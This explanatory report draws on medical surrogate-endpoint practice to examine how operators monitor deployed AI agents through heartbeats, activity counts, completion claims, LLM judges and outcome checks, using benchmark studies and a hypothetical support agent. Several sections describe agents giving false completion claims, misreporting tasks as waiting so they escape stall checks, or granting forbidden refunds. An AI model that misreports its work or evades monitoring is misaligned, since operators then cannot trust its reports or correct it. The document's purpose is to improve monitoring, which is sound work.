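# Surrogate endpoints and the monitoring of deployed AI agents

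## Surrogate endpoints in medicine and monitoring signals for AI agents

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, because the outcome is slow, rare or expensive to observe. Medicine has relied on surrogates for decades. For example, a trial of a blood pressure drug can measure blood pressure within months, while a trial that counted strokes might take years. People who run AI agents (software systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) want to know whether the agent does its job without causing harm, but they can more easily collect evidence that it is running, that it is busy and that no alarm has gone off. Those records are surrogates too. Medical researchers have developed definitions and tests for deciding when to trust a surrogate, partly because some surrogates failed badly, and much of that work also applies to monitoring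 agents.

### What a clinical trial measures

In the usual clinical trial, investigators randomly assign patients to a new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or the standard drug, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. They then follow both groups and compare their outcomes.

Investigators need an endpoint to compare anything. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes an endpoint as a precisely defined variable that reflects an outcome of interest and that investigators analyse statistically to answer a research question. An endpoint's definition typically specifies what to assess, when, with which instrument, and, where necessary, how to combine several assessments of one patient. For example,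 "death from any cause within two years of the first dose" would qualify as an endpoint, but "heart trouble" would be too vague.

Some endpoints measure how a patient feels, functions or survives. These outcomes matter in themselves, and this report calls them true endpoints. For an agent, the true endpoint is the job done or the harm avoided. A surrogate endpoint replaces that direct measure. Investigators expect it to predict the benefit, based on evidence from epidemiology, earlier treatments or the biology of the disease, but the working group notes that it does not measure the benefit. Most surrogates are biomarkers (measured characteristics of the body), such as blood cholesterol or hip bone density, which patients cannot feel.

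Why settle for a prediction? The Institute of Medicine's *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic Disease* (2010) records the reasons that Robert Temple of the FDA gave its committee, and the main ones are that the clinical outcome may be rare or may take years to develop, so that a surrogate allows a smaller and faster trial. Some invented numbers show how much smaller. Suppose 2 percent of patients on placebo have a stroke during the trial and the drug lowers that to 1.5 percent. Investigators who want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, need roughly this many patients in each group:

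7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

Now suppose the same drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 5 points in patients whose readings have a standard deviation of 15. The trial would need 7.85 × 2 × 15² ÷ 5², or about 140 patients per group, and their readings may be available within weeks. Fractures pose the same problem as strokes. FDA (2025) noted that osteoporosis trials with fracture endpoints are large and can take two to five years. In some cases, according to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, a trial that waited for the clinical outcome would be unethical.

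The FDA approved 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of surrogate endpoints. The agency classifies surrogates by the strength of their evidence. A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data, and can support accelerated approval of a drug for a serious disease. A *validated* surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that effects on it predict a specific benefit. But the FDA's public table lists more than 200 surrogates without stating the strength of evidence for each, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites reviews suggesting that many "validated" surrogates lack sufficient evidence of a link to a clinical outcome.

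Blood pressure is among the best surrogate endpoints, but even it is reliable only under certain conditions. The Institute of Medicine describes an analysis of 147 randomized trials in which the various classes of blood pressure drugs had broadly similar effects on heart disease and stroke for a given reduction in pressure. Because these drugs work in different ways, the lower pressure itself probably explains much of the benefit. Yet experts argued over the surrogate for decades before accepting it, and the link between blood pressure and heart disease that holds across adult age groups does not hold in children. ACE inhibitors, one class of these drugs, have at least ten known pharmacological effects, any of which could help or harm a patient in ways that a blood pressure reading would miss. Regulators therefore validate a surrogate for a specific context of use, meaning the population,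 kind of treatment and decision for which it has been shown to work.

### What an agent is and what its operators record

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that combine a large AI model with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks autonomously. The model reads an instruction, chooses an action such as a database query or an email, reads the result and chooses the next action. An agent counts as deployed once it does this for real users, in full production or in a pilot. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams whose agents prepared insurance approvals for clinicians, helped sales staff with customer care and sorted software incidents for engineers. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, agents can now work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and shop for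 goods.

Suppose an online shop runs a customer support agent that reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. Its operators could collect at least six kinds of signal.

The easiest signal to collect is a **liveness signal**, which is evidence that the agent's process is running or reporting. Examples are a heartbeat, a short message the software sends at regular intervals, and uptime, the share of time the service is available. The next easiest is an **activity count**, which measures how much the agent does, whatever the result. It might count emails sent, tool calls (requests to outside programs, such as the order database), or tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). Operators have good reasons to watch these numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a spike in messages between agents may indicate a loop, and that an unexpected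 rise in token costs often comes from agents that have become wordy or keep retrying a failed step. Both examples treat more activity as a bad sign, but a manager looking at a usage chart may well take it for a good one.

A **completion claim** is the agent's own statement that a task is done, either in words ("I have refunded your order") or by setting a status field to "resolved". An **LLM judge** is a language model that scores the agent's output or the whole transcript of its work. An **alert** fires when a measurement crosses a threshold the operators have set. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, among other things, because many failures are visible in the agent's steps even when its final answer looks fine. Operators also treat the absence of alerts as a signal, usually without deciding to.

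The last category is **outcomes**, such as whether the right amount of money reached the right customer. To check an outcome, somebody has to inspect the verified state, which is the condition of the database, file or physical object as checked independently of what the agent reports. For the invented shop, that means the payment ledger. Outcomes are the true endpoint, but they tend to arrive late. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose developers get feedback only from real consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Coding agents are a rare exception, because compilers and test suites give quick feedback.

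When no quick answer is available, teams mostly rely on people to evaluate their agents. Of the 31 respondents who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate a deployed agent, 74 percent used human review, 52 percent used an LLM judge and 42 percent used rule-based checks, with many combining methods. The sample is small, leans towards the researchers' professional networks and dates from 2025. Human review may still have been feasible because 68 percent of the deployed agents in the survey took at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that works for hours leaves far more to review, which puts more pressure on teams to rely on signals that need no reviewer.

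### Is the service up, and does it work?

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues sort the monitoring of AI systems after release into six categories. The right-hand column below applies each category to the invented shop.

| Category | The question it asks | A check on the invented support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Does the infrastructure deliver a consistent service? | Uptime, response time, failed connections to the order database |
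| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether customers receive the refunds they are due |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Whether customers understand the replies |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Whether a cleverly worded email can trigger a false refund |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Whether it handles personal data lawfully |
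| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers end up worse served |

Rao and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. The line between the top two rows, functionality and operational monitoring, matters most for choosing metrics. In their scheme, operational monitoring includes questions about how fast a model performs a task on given hardware and how much downtime it has, while functionality monitoring includes the question of how to detect that a model has become stale. Engineers can answer the operational questions with tools that long predate AI agents, and they get readings by the second without anyone judging whether an answer was right. Functionality monitoring requires known correct answers to compare with a system's output, and workshop participants told NIST that they lack good "ground truth" of this kind. Where such answers exist,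 they are often late or expensive to obtain.

The distinction is less clear in ordinary software, because a broken program often crashes or returns an error. A broken AI system frequently does neither. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, observe that such a system may stay available and return technically valid responses while its quality or safety deteriorates. Suppose the invented shop's payment provider changes its software so that it accepts each refund request but puts it in a queue that no one reads. The agent stays up, answers within seconds and logs no errors. These operational readings are all correct, even though no customer gets any money. A missing heartbeat is still worth waking someone for, because an agent that is down can't refund anyone.

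NIST developed the six categories through a fairly informal process. Its staff began with 23 papers and a draft scheme, then held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of its AI Consortium. The document gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, while the set of papers grew to 87. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The document is therefore a decent guide to what practitioners find hard, but not to how common each difficulty is.

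Participants find even the most basic step difficult. They described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Some blamed the variety of uses, since each requires its own metrics, which makes it harder to build common tools. Participants also named two problems that affect even well-prepared organizations. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data are plentiful, as they are for heartbeats and token counts.

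Naveed and colleagues, writing eight months later, give little reason to think the gap has closed. They still list agreement on what to monitor, and how to measure it, as an open problem. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate the monitoring in live production. There is even less evidence for agents. All of the review's coverage of whether agents carry out their tasks correctly comes from its non-academic sources, which are largely tool websites. An operator who buys a dashboard for agents may therefore have little beyond the vendor's word that its metrics reflect how well the agents do their tasks.

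### Accurate and still misleading

Medicine distinguishes between two kinds of test validation. *Analytical validation* establishes that a test performs well technically, for instance that it is accurate, sensitive and precise. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group states that this does not validate the test's usefulness. A blood test can measure a substance precisely without predicting who will live longer. *Clinical validation* establishes that the test identifies, measures or predicts the thing of interest.

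Most monitoring signals for agents would pass the analytical test easily. A heartbeat monitor rarely errs about whether a heartbeat arrived, and a token counter records token use accurately. Even a completion claim is an accurate record of what the agent claimed when the verified state contradicts it (a false success). Evidence of the clinical kind, that a signal predicts whether the job gets done, is much scarcer. Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of proxy metrics, measured against ground truth, among the field's unsolved problems. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that averages create false confidence, because a single success figure hides how consistent, robust and safe the agent is.

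A plausible explanation of why the signal should work does not fill that gap. Temple gave tumor size in cancer and a regular rhythm in patients with arrhythmia as examples of surrogates that seem obviously linked to the outcome, yet in a well-known trial, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats raised the death rate. The inference that more customers are getting help because an agent is closing more tickets relies on the same kind of explanation, with less science to support it.

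How much evidence a signal needs depends on how the operator uses it. The working group's glossary distinguishes a monitoring biomarker, which clinicians measure repeatedly to follow a patient's condition, from a surrogate endpoint, which investigators use to judge a treatment. Operators of agents tend to use one number for both purposes. The shop's resolution rate serves as a monitoring biomarker when someone checks it to see whether anything has broken. It becomes a surrogate endpoint when the shop compares the rate before and after a version change, meaning any change to the agent's model, prompt or tools, and keeps the new version because the rate went up. A version change can raise the rate without helping customers, just as a drug can improve a biomarker without helping patients.

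## Define the agent's job and its safety conditions before choosing metrics

Nobody can tell whether a surrogate works without first saying what it stands in for. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which adopts an international guideline, therefore recommends that a company start from the aim of its trial, define exactly what effect it wants to estimate (the *estimand*), and only then choose data and methods. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the same rule to studies of AI systems. Operators of agents often start with the metric instead, for example by treating a higher resolution rate as the agent's job because that rate is on the dashboard.

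A written endpoint also makes it harder to change the goal after seeing the results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials, cites a comparison of the protocols of 102 trials with their published reports. In 62 percent of the trials, the report had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the one supposed to matter most.

### The shop's numbers

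The invented online shop receives 10,000 support tickets a week. Its current agent, version A, marks 8,800 of them resolved. The shop calls a ticket *truly resolved* if the agent does not hand the customer to a human and the customer does not return within seven days. This endpoint comes from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), which also uses a support agent as its example. Version A truly resolves 6,900 tickets a week.

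So the dashboard shows a resolution rate of 88 percent when the true rate is 69 percent. Even if the agent marked every ticket that was truly resolved, at least 1,900 of the tickets it marked were not, which is more than one in five. When the shop later chooses between version A and a version B, it should compare their true resolution rates.

Real products use looser definitions. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its support agent, Fin. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, defines a resolution as a conversation in which the customer requests no further help after the last AI answer. Fin's reporting guide divides resolutions into "confirmed", where the customer writes something like "That helped", and "assumed". In a feature request to Intercom, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, Osmundsen (2026) objects that assumed resolutions include conversations where the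 customer simply stopped replying. He asked for a count of customers who open a new conversation within a chosen time, and Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026.

### Writing the true endpoint

The definition of the agent's job has to specify which tasks count, what event counts as success, how soon it must happen, who or what verifies it, and how to score a missing outcome.

The shop counts all 10,000 tickets, including those the agent can't handle. If it left out 1,000 tickets that the agent passed straight to staff, the same week would score 77 percent, and a new version could raise its score by passing on every hard ticket. FDA warns of a similar error in trials that compare only the patients who had some event after treatment began. Each drug affects which patients have the event, so the groups no longer match. The shop can safely exclude a ticket only for a reason known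 when the ticket arrives, such as spam.

Hand-offs are harder to score. The shop wants to measure the agent alone, so it counts a hand-off as a failure, much as a trial may count a patient who stops a drug because of side effects as, in FDA's words, "another mode of failure". Ignoring hand-offs and asking only whether anyone solved the customer's problem would measure the agent and the staff together. But some hand-offs are correct, and Intercom bills for some of them, when the client has set up a procedure that ends with a human. Under the shop's rule, a perfect agent would therefore score below 100 percent, and an agent could raise its score by keeping tickets it should hand off. The shop can still use the rule to compare versions, as long as it checks separately for tickets the agent wrongly kept.

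A window longer than seven days would include more returning customers, but it would delay the answer and include people who return about something else. The shop counts every return because that rule needs no judgment, and staff read a sample to estimate how many concern a new problem. The shop could choose the window better by following one batch of tickets for two months and plotting when customers come back.

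The verifier must not depend on the agent's own account. Here the ticket system records hand-offs, but customers who come back are harder to find. As evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, pointed out on Intercom's forum, Intercom withdraws a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but a customer who emails or phones three days later creates a new record with no link to the old one. Another participant described a way to find these customers by exporting the contacts from every channel, cleaning up email addresses and phone numbers, matching on the customer, and flagging any contact within 72 hours and again within seven days. Nobody in the thread reported how often customers switch channels. One participant, whose team handles about 2,000 conversations a month, had found only a handful of false resolutions in several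 audits. Forum posts are weak evidence, and some of the posters sell auditing tools, so the shop should measure this itself.

Some outcomes will be missing. FDA separates events that are informative about the patient, such as stopping a drug, from data that investigators failed to collect, for instance because the trial ended too soon. A hand-off is an informative event, but a customer whose new email address matches nothing in the records is a case of missing data, and scoring that customer as a success or a failure would be a guess. If the shop can't trace 400 customers in some week, it should calculate the rate twice, once with all 400 as successes and once with all 400 as failures. The two rates differ by four points, so a two-point gain over the previous week would be weak evidence of improvement.

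The endpoint is the share of non-spam tickets opened in a calendar week that meet two conditions. The agent must answer the ticket without a hand-off, and the customer must not contact the shop on any channel within seven days of the agent's last message. The shop publishes the number of untraceable customers alongside this share.

This definition still wrongly counts a case as truly resolved when the customer gives up in disgust or hasn't yet noticed that the refund never came.

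### Harms as separate endpoints

An agent that granted every refund request would probably do well on true resolution, because customers who get their money back rarely return to complain. The shop therefore also needs endpoints for harm, and it has to track them separately instead of averaging them with resolution.

Suppose an update raises an agent's true resolution rate from 69 to 71 percent, but the agent now sends 20 customers' home addresses to strangers each week, up from none. The share of tickets without a privacy breach falls from 100 to 99.8 percent. A manager who averages the two percentages sees the score rise from 84.5 to 85.4.

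Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. They calculate a separate safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. The formula gives the same score, 0.99, to an agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1 percent of tasks and one that commits a low-severity violation on 4 percent. The shop should therefore also report frequency and severity separately and treat any deterioration as a breach of a hard limit, as Rabanser and colleagues do.

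For customer service, they check that the agent makes no unauthorized changes, charges and refunds the correct amounts, verifies identity, and resists customers who try to get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested. The shop's list adapts these constraints and adds others to cover what its true endpoint leaves out.

| Harm | Event that counts | Verifier |
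|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | A refund or charge that differs from what the order and policy allow | Payment ledger and order record |
| Broken promise | The agent announces a refund and the ledger shows none after two days | Payment ledger |
| Exposed account | The agent reveals or changes account details before checking identity | Access log |
| Forbidden exception | A customer talks the agent into a credit that the policy rules out | Staff who read transcripts |
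| Withheld hand-off | The agent keeps a ticket that the rules assign to a person | Staff who read transcripts |

Each row also needs a time window and a severity grade. CONSORT distinguishes harms that investigators look for systematically from those they learn of only when patients report them. A nightly ledger check is systematic, while a complaints inbox relies on people to report harms. CONSORT cites a review of 184 drug trials in which 28 percent gave no details of how they collected data on harms. Very rare harms need separate methods.

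Some researchers prefer a gate, under which a task counts as a success only if the agent also broke no rule. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) applied a gate to three models on τ-bench, a simulated customer service test, and found that 27 to 78 percent of the reported successes included a violation. The violations varied widely in seriousness, from misreporting a price to leaving a customer's question unanswered, and a language model judged them. A gate stops success from offsetting harm within a single task, but the separate counts are still needed because one disastrous ticket in 10,000 lowers a gated success rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

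### Jobs with several outcomes, or late ones

Many agents have more than one job. The shop's agent issues refunds and changes delivery addresses, and a single resolution rate for both can change with the mix of tickets even if the agent stays the same. If the agent truly resolves 60 percent of refund tickets and 90 percent of address changes, the combined rate is 75 percent when the two are equally common and 78 percent in a week when address changes make up 60 percent of tickets. The shop should name one primary endpoint for decisions and report the rate for each ticket type beneath it. CONSORT similarly recommends that trials combining several events into one outcome also describe each component as an outcome of its own.

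Open-ended work, such as writing research briefs, leaves no record that shows whether the agent succeeded. Trials of depression treatments have the same problem, and one of CONSORT's examples counts the patients whose score on a standard rating scale falls by at least half within eight weeks. The operator of a brief-writing agent could count the briefs accepted within two days, without a major correction, by an editor who doesn't know which version of the agent wrote them. Editors will disagree about borderline briefs, but the operator can measure how often.

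When an outcome takes time to observe, people are tempted to measure it early. On the morning after the week ends, Monday's tickets have had nearly seven days for a customer to return, and Sunday's have had one. An early reading of the true resolution rate tends to be too high, because the rate can only fall as more customers return. It also favors the version the shop launched most recently, whose tickets have had the least time. The shop should compare only batches that have had the full seven days. Where the outcome takes months, as with the insurance agent that Pan and colleagues described, the operator still defines it in full and measures it on a sample, but uses a surrogate in the meantime.

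### When the outcome measure is itself wrong

A score can be wrong even when the grader checks the verified state. The best-documented case is τ-bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. The grader compares the final database with an answer key and, on some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for required text.

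In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of 13 models on these tasks. They looked first for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks where stronger models did relatively worse. They then gave two LLM judges the transcript, the policy and the answer key, asked whether each failure should have counted as a pass, and checked every task by hand. They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors, including a cabin upgrade tool that changed only the price.

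None of this was visible in the scores. Kirgis and colleagues measured pass^5, an estimate of the chance that an agent succeeds on a task five times out of five. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average across the 13 models from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, so the models must have averaged under 2 percent on those tasks.

The corrected figure is still provisional, however. The judges were instructed to stop whenever a run had passed, so this search could find only errors that made agents look worse. Other errors make agents look better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing scores 38 percent on the original airline tasks, because many of them require only an unchanged database and no particular reply. People also disagree about which tasks are faulty. A separate manual review at Amazon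 flagged 24 tasks and matched the verdicts of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50. The two LLM judges caught nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones, so they are more useful for finding tasks to review than for deciding which are faulty.

The logs also showed how agents failed. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both now old models, had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The sample is small, and an LLM judge supplied the labels. Still, a pass rate doesn't distinguish an agent that gives up from one that gives away money, which is another reason to count harms separately.

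Missing outcomes distorted the same benchmark. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a public leaderboard on which a general-purpose agent trailed one built for τ-bench by 13 points. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general agent often closed its conversations without triggering it. Only 51 percent of its runs received a grade, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all, the two agents tied. He recommends printing the graded share beside every score. Most readers would have been suspicious of a score listed as "30 percent, 51 percent graded".

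Even a correct repair to a benchmark changes what it measures. A new release of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, changed the success criteria for 14 airline tasks. When Liu re-scored 800 old runs under the new criteria, 77 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

The shop's staff should likewise read a random sample of tickets scored as successes and failures, since correcting mistakes found only among the failures can only raise the score. They should also run a few tickets with known answers through the scoring program, including one where the agent does nothing. The shop should date its definition so that, when the seven-day rule changes, it can re-score old weeks before comparing them with new ones.

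### When no surrogate is needed

A program can compare the order, the policy and the payment ledger for every refund ticket each night at almost no cost, so a surrogate would add error without saving anything. For agents that take actions, a later participant in the thread on Intercom's forum suggested finding the conversations where the reply promises a refund and checking whether the billing system recorded one.

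A check that is easy to run still has to cover the outcome that matters. The τ-bench grader is automatic and easy to run, but it passed an agent that did nothing. You can use a ledger to confirm that the money moved, but not to judge whether advice about a faulty kettle was any good.

Once the shop automatically matches customers across channels, it can also measure the seven-day rate across all tickets with little extra effort. It can use that rate for decisions that can wait a week, such as whether to keep a new version after a trial run. It needs a surrogate when it must decide tonight whether to withdraw a release, or when its engineers ship changes too often to evaluate each one for a week.

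## Check what heartbeats and activity counts show

On the night of a release, the invented shop has no seven-day outcomes, but it has liveness signals and activity counts, which arrive within seconds and cost almost nothing to collect. The table lists four of them, starting with the one least directly related to the agent's job.

| Signal | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The process is running | The program crashed or never started | It may hang, or have no network connection |
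| A heartbeat arrived | The machine is off or out of contact | The part of the program that does the work may be stuck |
| The agent is making calls | The agent is idle | The calls may fail, repeat or achieve nothing |
| A progress counter is rising | The agent is stuck on one step | The steps may lead nowhere |

*AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a system for assigning work to agents and keeping records of it. Operators can see when each agent last sent a heartbeat, but Hong notes that this shows only that the agent reported recently. To evaluate what the agent did, an operator needs other records, such as a receipt from the service on which it acted.

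### Why a heartbeat can outlive the work

A program can run several threads, or sequences of instructions, side by side. Suppose the shop's developers give the heartbeat its own thread and set the interval to ten seconds. A second thread reads a ticket, calls the language model, queries the order database and writes a reply. At midnight the database connection drops in the middle of a query, and because nobody set a time limit, the second thread waits indefinitely. The heartbeat thread isn't involved in the query, so it keeps sending its signal every ten seconds, and the dashboard shows a healthy agent all night. At 10,000 tickets a week, or about 60 an hour, some 480 customers are waiting by eight in the morning.

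*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format in which agents built by different developers can report their state to a status server. It is a draft from October 2026, and no standards body has adopted it. Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, and the server marks it "unreachable" after 2.5 intervals of silence, which allows for one lost message and some network delay. The draft also recommends sending the heartbeat from the main work loop instead of a separate thread. The stuck query would then have stopped the shop agent's heartbeats, and with a ten-second interval, the server would have marked the agent unreachable after 25 seconds of silence.

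This design can raise false alarms. A loop that waits 40 seconds for a slow reply from the model sends no heartbeats during that time, so the server would mark a healthy agent unreachable. The shop could lengthen the interval to 20 seconds, which raises the limit to 50 seconds. Or its developers could have the loop do other things while it waits, but then it could again keep sending heartbeats while a ticket is stuck.

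ASP's progress counter covers that case. The agent increases the counter each time it finishes a step, such as getting a reply from the model or looking up an order, and sends the current value with each heartbeat. It also declares how long it can go without progress. If the counter doesn't change for that long during a task, the server labels the agent "stalled", even if heartbeats keep arriving. Tasks waiting for a person's approval or another agent's result don't trigger the label. Gosmar and colleagues recommend setting the time limit separately for each agent and, where useful, each type of task, because generating an image can take far longer than writing text. The mechanism is optional in the draft.

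### Who decides what counts as progress?

In ASP, the agent raises its own activity counter, and the server cannot tell whether a step helped anyone. In the earlier example, a payment provider accepts refund requests and puts them in a queue that no one reads. Each request is a completed tool call, so the counter rises. It would also rise by 3,600 an hour if the agent looked up the same order once a second. The agent itself reports whether a task is waiting for approval, so an agent that wrongly reports a task as waiting escapes the stall check. ASP allows a maximum duration for each task, which would eventually catch both the loop and the misreported task. It would not catch a compromised agent, which, as Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge, can send valid heartbeats and false reports indefinitely.

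An honest agent can also make steady progress and finish nothing. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks and recorded all 800 runs in full. In one run, the agent built a simulation of people and AI processing archives and got a defensible result. It then decided that its metric was flawed, wrote a second simulation, found it too slow and started to simplify it. The run ended after about 27 minutes with nothing delivered. A counter of completed steps would have gone up for most of that time.

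It helps if something other than the agent records its progress. ASP lets other components report problems with an agent, such as repeated timeouts when they call it, and shows these reports beside the agent's own account. On some tasks, Hong's system collects a receipt from the service where the work took place. In one test, an agent retrieved a list of eight computing assets for an organization, and the central service's receipt matched the agent's evidence. The test was very small, but the shop could apply the idea by counting only refunds that appear in the payment ledger. That count would have stayed at zero during the incident with the unread queue.

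### More reports, hardly any repairs

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of both agents' activity and their results. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The benchmark puts an agent in charge of a live demonstration system, such as an online shop made up of 20 small services, while a program introduces faults on a schedule. About sixty faults arrive over an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, and each lasts four to twelve minutes before the program removes it. The agent wakes every two minutes, reads the alerts and can inspect the system, file incident reports or make changes such as restarting a service or undoing a recent update. Tian and colleagues tested ten methods on three such systems. They credited a repair only if the agent had intervened and the system's records confirmed the recovery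 before the program removed the fault.

As the faults accumulated, the agents wrote far more reports. ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, went from 3.9 reports per wake-up to 35.5. ORBIT, an agent that Tian and colleagues built for the benchmark, went from 13.3 to 152.2. ReAct's inspections of the system rose much less, from 8.9 to 13.8. The most successful method, a fixed script with no language model, repaired 2.4 percent of the faults on average.

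ORBIT never changed anything in the system. At each wake-up, it publishes a status and a tentative cause for every open incident, which is largely why its reports multiplied as the backlog grew. The number of reports mostly reflected how much was still broken, but a manager who saw 152 of them every two minutes might reasonably think the agent was coping with a busy night.

Counting only the actions that change the system would not have fixed the metric. ReAct took 46 such actions, 44 of which targeted faults that nobody repaired. Another method, RAG, took 68 actions over three runs without repairing anything, and users of those services had about 50 percent more failed or slow requests than with no agent. With a different language model, RAG did slightly better than no agent. Each of these comparisons relies on a single recording of the system without an agent, so the exact size of the harm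 is uncertain.

Token use was no better a guide. The method with the highest overall score, 41.3 out of 100, used about 0.7 million tokens per run. Another method with the same language model used 7.1 million and scored 3.7. Some employers now rank their staff by token use, and ranking these agents that way would have put the second method well ahead of the first.

The repair rates probably understate what agents can do, because Tian and colleagues tested two inexpensive models, neither the most capable available, on a schedule harsher than a typical hour of real operations. When they gave ReAct only five faults and left each one open until the end of the run, it repaired half of them. With ten faults it repaired 18 percent, against 0.6 percent in the full-length runs. The shorter runs differed in several ways besides load, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But for someone choosing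 a metric, the useful finding is that reports rose about tenfold while repairs stayed close to zero, and a stronger agent would not make the report count more reliable.

### A successful exit with nothing delivered

When a program ends, the system that ran it records a return code, which by convention is 0 if the program ended normally. Operators often treat a 0 as evidence that the job is finished. ASP can include the same assumption, because when it reads logs in OpenTelemetry, a widely used format, it translates an agent call that ended with the status "OK" into a "completed" task.

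In another of the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues collected, the agent had to train a model and submit its predictions. It timed the training on artificial data, realized that its first reading was far too slow because the hardware was still warming up, and measured again. Then it timed the process on real data and halved its estimate of the speed. It started the training in the background, scheduled a wake-up for itself and ended its turn. The session closed before the wake-up came, and the container (the isolated environment in which the agent worked) shut down with the training unfinished. The run was recorded as a "success" with return code 0, although the agent had submitted no predictions and its training log was empty.

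This run would have scored well on almost any measure of activity. An LLM judge might also have rated it highly, because LLM judges can mistake activity for success. A one-line check that a predictions file existed would have caught the failure.

Nobody knows how common this exact failure is. Fei and colleagues' AI judge, which could open each run's files, found a delivery failure in 201 of the 800 runs. The rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 54% for Qwen3.7-Max. That category also includes runs that delivered something unusable, such as a broken script. Fei and colleagues do not report how many of the 201 ended with a "success" status, though they told their judge that the status does not indicate quality.

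### A shop that stayed open and a bank that counted calls

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison quotes the agent's instructions in a blog post, also titled *Project Vend*. They gave it the task of generating profits, so profit was the true endpoint from the start. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept busy. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it tracked down suppliers of Dutch specialty foods and set up a service for advance orders. But it also handed out discounts and gave some items away, and Anthropic reported that the business did not make money.

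In a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London, although it still could not reliably make a profit on even the most popular items. The shop was open in both phases, so a check that it was running would not have distinguished the earlier losses from the later improvement. Profit figures showed the improvement but not its cause, because Anthropic had changed several things at once and its employees, who were also the customers, had grown tired of pressing the agent for deals.

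Anthropic also added a second agent as manager, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite the manager. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Under ASP's rule, a sent message can count as a step of work, so these chats could have counted as steady progress.

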